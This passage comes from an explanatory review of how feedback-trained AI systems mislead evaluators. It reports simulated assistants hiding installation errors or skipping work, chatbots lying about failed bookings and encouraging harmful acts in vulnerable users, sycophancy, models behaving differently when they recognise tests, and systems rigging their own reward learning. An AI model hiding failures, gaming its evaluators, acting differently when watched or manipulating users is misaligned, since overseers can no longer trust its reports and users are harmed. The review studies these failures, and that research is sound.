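and the formula then uses G_obs in place of the real value. For a clean log in our example, G_obs is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it mistakes G_obs for the real value and trains the system to maximise it.

Evaluators can err in both directions. The overestimation error is the average amount by which they overrate the system's runs, counting any run they don't overrate as zero. The underestimation error is the same for runs they underrate. Version A has neither. Half of version B's runs fail, and evaluators credit each of them with 0.9 instead of 0, which gives an overestimation error of 0.45. The other half succeed, and evaluators credit them with 0.9 instead of 1, which gives an underestimation error of 0.05. For any system,

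apparent value − real value = overestimation error − underestimation error

and for version B this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.45 − 0.05.

A system shows deceptive inflation, compared with an alternative, if evaluators overestimate it more and rate it higher. Version B shows deceptive inflation compared with version A. A system shows overjustification, again compared with an alternative, if evaluators underestimate it less but its real value is lower. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

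Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on partial observations goes wrong. They compare the system that gets the best possible ratings with the one that is really best, in the case where neither is best by both standards. The first has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the second, so the gap between its two values is wider. By the equation above, the gap can widen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the system's ratings are higher, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because its real value is lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

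The definition of "deceptive" here refers only to evaluators' errors and ratings, not to intent. A system can meet it without representing the evaluator, because training keeps whatever behavior scores well.

Lang and colleagues also trained simple simulated assistants to install two programs in turn, with simulated evaluators who read the log. In one scenario, the assistant could attempt the second installation normally, attempt it with error messages switched off, or skip it. Evaluators who saw no message considered a hidden failure and a skipped installation equally likely. The assistant learned to switch off the error messages.

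In the other scenario, the log normally showed no output when the second installation succeeded. When evaluators were 90% sure that no output meant success, the assistant learned to skip the installation, because skipping it also produced no output. When they were only 10% sure, it learned to write a long, detailed log that they disliked reading. Making evaluators more suspicious therefore only replaces the first failure with the second.

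### When a model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough

RLHF goes wrong here because its human model is misspecified, so an obvious remedy is to give the learning system a model of what evaluators believe. Suppose the system knows that evaluators are 90% sure when they see a clean log, and it learns from their choices that they value a clean log at 0.9, on a scale where a visible failure is worth 0. If s is the value of a success and f the value of a hidden failure, then

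0.9s + 0.1f = 0.9

The true values, s = 1 and f = 0, fit this equation, but so do s = 0.8 and f = 1.8. A system that settled on the second pair would aim for hidden failures. If the evaluators also give a value of 1 to a log that confirms success, then s must be 1 and f must be 0, so the system recovers the true reward even though the evaluators were often wrong about what had happened.

Lang and colleagues call whatever the ratings leave undetermined the ambiguity, and write it as

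ker B ∩ im Γ

Here B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, written as a matrix. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the values of events that would leave all the ratings the same, such as lowering s by 0.2 and raising f by 1.8. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards for each moment into a total value for a run, and im Γ contains all the totals it can produce. If ker B and im Γ share only the zero change, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant, which does not affect any decision.

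In the scenario with switched-off error messages, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched the messages off, so a system can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the ratings. It could infer that switching off the messages is itself enormously valuable, and that inference would be consistent with every rating.

Lang and colleagues built the evaluators' true beliefs into the learning process in four settings where ordinary training had failed. The assistant learned the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, it still hid its errors because some ambiguity remained. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

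They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. But even a modest error in the beliefs can cause a large error in the values. In our example, a system that assumes evaluators are 89% sure, instead of 90%, infers that a hidden failure is worth 0.09, and one that assumes 85% infers 0.33. The error grows quickly because evaluators give hidden failures little weight, so their ratings contain little information about them.

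### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a server. In their model, the evaluator scores code by adding up the features they believe it has, weighted by how much they like or dislike each one.

Suppose a reviewer values valid code at 3, and a security hole lowers that value by 5. The reviewer gives a valid sample with an unnoticed hole a score of 3, the same as a safe one. If they never notice a hole in any sample, a learning system can't tell from their scores how they feel about holes, and it may learn to treat holes as good. But if they spot a hole in just one other valid sample and score it −2, the system can work out that a hole lowers the value by 5. If it also has the information that the reviewer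 missed the hole in the first sample, it can correct that score from 3 to −2, so the mistake does no lasting harm.

This still requires the designer to know which features matter to the evaluator and when the evaluator will miss them. Lang and Forré relax the requirement with "belief model covering", in which the designer specifies a family of possibilities broad enough to include the true model. Whatever the evaluator's true values are, this broader model must be able to reproduce both the real worth of every outcome and the scores the evaluator would give. If it also leaves no ambiguity, any reward that fits the scores gives the right values, and the designer never has to identify the true model.

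The second condition is hard to meet. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the evaluator always leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the true model does. Allowing for more kinds of evaluator therefore lowers the risk of misspecification, but the designer may need more varied ratings to rule out the wrong rewards.

Lang and Forré suggest building the broad model from the internal representations of a large language model, which may contain most of the concepts that evaluators use. They present this as a preliminary proposal and leave the experiments to later work. It would work if a simple weighted sum could translate those representations into the evaluator's concepts, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes. The evaluator's beliefs seem harder to get right. Language models have predicted that people choose between gambles more rationally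 than they do, and a model that made a similar mistake about evaluators would predict that they notice gaps they actually miss.

### An experiment with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. People evaluated the models' work on two tasks with known right answers, before and after training.

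In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, far too little time to read it all. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

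Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about these passages. The other used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

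Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The table shows the change in approval, how often evaluators' verdicts were wrong, and how often they approved a wrong answer. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, rewarded for convincing arguments | Reading, rewarded for general chatbot preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
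| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, so they would have done better by tossing a coin without considering the passage or the argument.

Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so reduced effort does not explain the increase either.

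Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by starting to defend one option and ending by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test an evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

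When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

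The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design. Rewarding a model for passing two simple tests gives it no reason to handle difficult cases, so its programs unsurprisingly passed other simple tests. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by showing that it correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59, compared with 0.63). The reading result with Chatbot Arena preferences is more worrying, because companies use this kind of feedback and nobody designed it to be exploitable.

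Both models had only about 7 billion parameters and limited room to improve at these tasks. For a more capable model, being right might be easier than being convincing. The same problem could return on tasks at the limit of that model's ability, where the evaluators would be checking harder work.

Replacing people with automatic tests does not remove the problem, because a test also scores only part of the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes any such score as a compression of what developers want, in which very different behaviours can receive the same number. For example, a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the same answer.

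### The honest reporter and the human simulator

Evaluators who can't see everything could ask the system what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why it is hard to train a system to answer honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The videos may look the same, but the AI must work out that someone will tamper with the camera before it can predict what the camera will show.

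Developers could add a second part to the system, a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple scenes where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer that a person would reach from watching the video.

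| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

In the training scenes, people can tell what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and receive the same score. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher. Suppose they label 10,000 scenes and get 50 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while a perfect simulator reproduces every mistake and disagrees with none. The human simulator models people so accurately that it is useless to an overseer whom the camera has fooled, because it repeats the overseer's mistake.

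In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for training methods that reliably produce the direct translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with what really happens, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos match. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the events a person would consider possible.

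Another proposal uses a series of hypothetical thefts in which the thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until the screen no longer shows up on video. At that point the direct translator's answer barely changes, while the simulator's flips. Training could therefore penalise sudden changes in answers. This fails if the predictor stores information in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning. The direct translator would then have to change its answers suddenly too.

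ARC rejects a method if it can think of one plausible situation in which the method fails, so its counterexamples don't show that real systems usually become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues themselves think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers, who see the same reports, cannot directly check answers about it.

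As in the vault example, an honest system and one that gives whatever answer the evaluation would accept can behave identically throughout training, so feedback on behaviour cannot distinguish them. They may start to differ only later, for example if the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers don't realise it. An honest system that knows about the fault would estimate the wind from the other measurements, while the other system would report no wind because the developers would believe that.

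The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is. It also leaves open methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining how a system arrives at its answers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later attempt to tell whether the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault or that someone will tamper with the cameras.

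### Models that recognise a test

Overseers usually look most closely at a system while they are testing it. If the system can tell a test from real use, even an accurate test may show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can encourage this, because a model that repeatedly benefits from shortcuts may learn to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task.

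Researchers often measure this ability by giving a model transcripts and asking it whether each one comes from a test. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Needham and colleagues tried this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task.

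*EvalDetectBench* shows that these scores depend on which question researchers ask and which model wrote the transcripts. A question that works well for one model may not work for another. The paper also distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to think, unprompted, about whether it is being tested. This tendency is harder to measure.

How often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested can differ widely from how often it identifies tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for two Claude models from Anthropic. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.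 Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. The figures don't show whether Opus 4.6 recognised many tests without saying so or considered the question only when asked.

Some researchers therefore look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models it examined. As with probes for a user's age or education, this shows that the information is present, not that the model acts on it. Models may also recognise what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests it was given.

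Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Schoen and colleagues, who added thoughts about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and found that this changed how often the models acted covertly. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. The first result is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the thoughts directly. In the second, something else about the situation might cause both the mention of testing and the safer behaviour.

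If a model mistakes a test for real use, the test works as intended, because the model behaves as it would with a real user. The opposite mistake may make the model too cautious, so that it refuses a reasonable request, or less careful, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 0.1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 2% of the tasks it classifies as real, and that it misclassifies one real task in ten as a test. It then acts harmfully in about 1.8% of real tasks. If it recognises half of all tests, testers measure a rate of about 1.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, they measure about 0.3%, roughly a sixth of the true rate.

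The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that pre-release tests could miss dangerous capabilities, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Some critics of human modelling argue more broadly that any audit is less independent when the system models the overseers who carry it out.

Testers could correct their results if they knew how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour. Counting the times a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises tests. To measure the change in behaviour, testers need to know how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

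## Adapting to individual users, from sycophancy to manipulation

A language model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who rates its answers, so training on those ratings can teach it to exploit only the weaknesses that most evaluators share. Users reveal much more about themselves when they describe their problems, mention their jobs and opinions, and come back the next day. They also sometimes rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model trained on this feedback can learn which users approve of which answers, and treat those users differently.

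Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users approve of sound advice and dislike flattery, while the other 2% approve only of flattery. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and flattering everyone gets 2%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets 100%, so training favours any cue that separates them. But if the chatbot mistakes more than about 2% of the ordinary users for flattery-seekers, it loses more approval than it gains, so targeted flattery raises approval only if the chatbot's model of its users is accurate.

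### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns such cues through training. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

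At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds:

- Users in therapy-like conversations wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users who wanted to book a trip could not see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling.
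- Users who were undecided about a harmful act got advice that left out its drawbacks.
- Users who asked about politics got strong agreement, however extreme their views.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions suggested independence. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to target the users who rewarded encouragement when the descriptions differed in other ways, so the result didn't depend on the hint of gullibility.

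Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training. A benchmark whose questions contain no sign of a vulnerable user never triggers the behaviour. Testing on a realistic mix of users could also miss it. A random sample of 100 users from this population has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users, and in a sample with the expected two, the model would still behave well 98% of the time.

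The obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding conventional safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

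These experiments show that a model can learn during training to use a cue that a user is vulnerable, if one exists. They provide little evidence of how many real users are vulnerable in this way, because the researchers wrote both the vulnerability and the signs of it into the simulation. The researchers did not try the training on real people, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about drugs or violence, hard to justify. They found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

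Widely used models also treat users differently, though in a milder way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 of them, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, on 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message made a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it. The study doesn't show that training on approval caused this difference. The models could also have learned it from ordinary text, since people often avoid arguing with someone who clearly won't listen.

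### Where sycophancy comes from

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether people prefer more agreeable answers in three datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains judgments by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, which contains users' votes; and Community Alignment, which contains judgments by people in five countries. For each pair of answers, they recorded which was more agreeable. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

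| Collection | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement on invalid moral claims, so the preference depends on who gives the ratings and what they think their job is.

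A weak preference can still affect training. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable of two answers 59% of the time. Under the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1, a reward model with no other information about the answers would score the more agreeable one about 0.35 points higher. That advantage is small, but a model can gain it on many questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

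Researchers trained a small model on ratings from another language model, which was instructed to reward qualities such as supportiveness. Nobody mentioned sycophancy when generating the instructions, but those for "social harmony" told the rater to avoid contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For 20 qualities that the researchers picked as likely to cause trouble, the trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite qualities. Qualities picked at random had no consistent effect.

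### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

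OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this change and others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

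OpenAI's tests failed for a reason similar to one Williams and colleagues describe. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the model had been trained partly to win users' approval, so a trial that measured approval could not reveal that the model was winning it in the wrong way. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

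This account comes from the company itself, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes. It is still good evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it does not show that GPT-4o had learned to single out vulnerable users.

### What memory and profiles add

Chatbots increasingly store facts about their users and insert them into later conversations, which gives the model a written description of the user in addition to whatever its activations represent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such descriptions by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

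A profile of somebody else made little difference, so simply having a profile in the prompt doesn't explain the effect. Putting a long, unrelated conversation about science between the profile and the message weakened the effect. Each message was written to suit a particular invented person, so the right profile may also have made the claim seem more plausible. Real profiles are often sparse or out of date, so they might have less effect.

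Other studies broadly agree, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is bad at building profiles. In *PersistBench* (2026), most models nearly always endorsed the beliefs in a user's stored memories, with average failure rates above 92% in every domain. They did so much less often when the researchers switched memory off. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant confirms a memory that it never stored. For example, a reviewer might say "as I told you, we don't support customers abroad", and the assistant might agree although the reviewer had never told it that before.

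Sycophancy also appears to affect the people who receive it. A 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to be considerate towards others and more dependent on the AI. Dependence matters for oversight because a reviewer who relies on an assistant's reassurance is less likely to check its work.

### Sycophancy as a reasonable conclusion from a wrong model

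So far, this section has treated sycophancy as the result of rewarding approval. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute it to a system acting sensibly on a misspecified model of the world.

The argument uses Berk-Nash rationalizability, an idea from economics. The system can represent only certain models of the world, and none of them is right. It adopts the one that best fits the consequences of its own past actions, then takes the action that looks best under that model. The action produces new data, and the cycle repeats. A behaviour can persist if the data it generates leads the system to a model under which the same behaviour looks best again.

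Suppose an assistant is trying to give correct answers, but it can only interpret a thumbs-up as proof that an answer is correct. Its users are wrong 40% of the time, but 90% of them approve when it agrees with them and only 70% approve when it corrects them. The assistant concludes that agreeing is right 90% of the time and correcting is right 70% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. More ratings only make it more confident, because it cannot represent an answer that is both popular and wrong.

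Xu and colleagues prove that, depending on the rewards, sycophancy can persist in this way or the system can alternate endlessly between sycophancy and honesty. In their experiments on six model families, safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of rewards. They conclude that developers should change what a system can believe instead of only adjusting its rewards.

It is hard to tell how often this explanation applies, because a system that simply pursues approval would also agree with everyone, without being mistaken about anything. But teaching a system that people sometimes approve of incorrect answers would help only if the system aims to be correct. The models that Williams and colleagues trained seem to have pursued approval, since they singled out the users who would reward bad advice.

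### Learning processes that a system can steer

A system that learns its goal from people while acting on that goal may have a reason to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to someone who has that goal, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 to someone who has that one, because it is harder to achieve.

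If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother even if it loses 1 point for asking her, whichever goal it ends up with, because the remaining 9 points are still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A coding assistant that learns its goal from reviewers, and can influence which reviewer sees its patch, has the same reason to pick a lenient one.

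A riggable process can also lead a system to avoid learning. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent scored higher by its own calculation if it never asked them. Without asking, it treated both goals as equally likely, so it went straight to the banker's money and calculated its score as 4.9. Its score was −0.1 under the goal its parents would have named.

A process can go wrong even if it is unriggable, meaning that nothing the system does changes the goal it expects to end up with, on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two possible goals, a white win and a black win, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing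 on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, which they call uninfluenceable. The goal must depend only on facts about the world that the system cannot change, so that asking people can only reveal it. They explain the difference with instructions about an envelope:

- "Pursue the goal that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" is safe from influence.
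- "Pursue the goal that will be in this envelope in an hour" is not, because the system can write its own.
- "Pursue the goal that someone would have put in this envelope if we had never switched you on" is safe again. The system can still write a note, but the note tells it nothing about what would have happened without it.

The method behind the third instruction can make any learning process uninfluenceable, at least in theory, but the system would have to work out what people would have said in a world without it, and the designers would have to define this precisely. The method also conflicts with ordinary oversight. Designers who expect to make mistakes will want to be able to modify the learning process while it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable.

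### People whose wants change

People's wants change, partly because of the systems they use, but the envelope assumes that there is a right answer about what people want and that the system only has to avoid tampering with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models these changes by writing the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′). The system takes action a in situation s, which leads to situation s′, and θ stands for everything about the person that affects their judgment, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation.

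In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so he rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Three exposures score 100 in total, so a system that maximises the sum of these ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob's later satisfaction is real, so his later ratings don't show that anything went wrong.

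Judging everything by what Bob originally wanted would protect him here. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

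Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers to the question of which wants should count:

| Which wants count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | The system may change them into wants that are easier to satisfy. |
| The person's wants at the end | The system may do anything that leaves the person satisfied, whatever they wanted before. |
| The person's wants at the start | The system may stop people from changing their minds, or push them into a life they will hate. |
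| The wants the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people develop better wants than those, and may still influence them. |
| The person's wants at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do very little. |
| The person's wants right now, ignoring the future | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays. |
| One set of wants that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it. |
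| All the wants the person could come to have, each of which must favour the system over its absence | Often the only acceptable system is one that does nothing. |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems that maximise engagement resemble the first row. Standard training on human feedback resembles the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

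The choice between these rows is partly a moral one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could also describe desirable influence. For instance, someone might dislike their first few exercise sessions and later be glad that an assistant insisted on them. That person's ratings would be the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no general solution exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which wants should count.

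### How far AI can change people's minds

These theories show why a system might try to influence people, but not whether it would succeed. To test this, most experiments measure persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also distinguishes how well a model manipulates people from how inclined it is to do so. In the experiments below, researchers told the models to persuade, so the results concern only ability.

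*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

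The AI also raised more money. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come mainly from how much the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

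An AI can therefore out-persuade experts without knowing much about the individual it is talking to. It is less clear how much personal data would add. In tests published in 2025, neither tailoring a political message to its reader nor letting the reader discuss the issue with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Other research suggests that the benefit of tailoring depends on the topic. Tappin and colleagues found that targeted and random messages both changed opinions on a universal basic income, but only targeted messages clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. These studies tailored arguments to people's characteristics, but did not test what a system could learn about someone from months of conversation and feedback.

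Models can also be told to mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief, and people trusted the AI more when it argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

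### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences from it, which gave the chatbot personal information to use.

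For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the topic arose naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from no effect.

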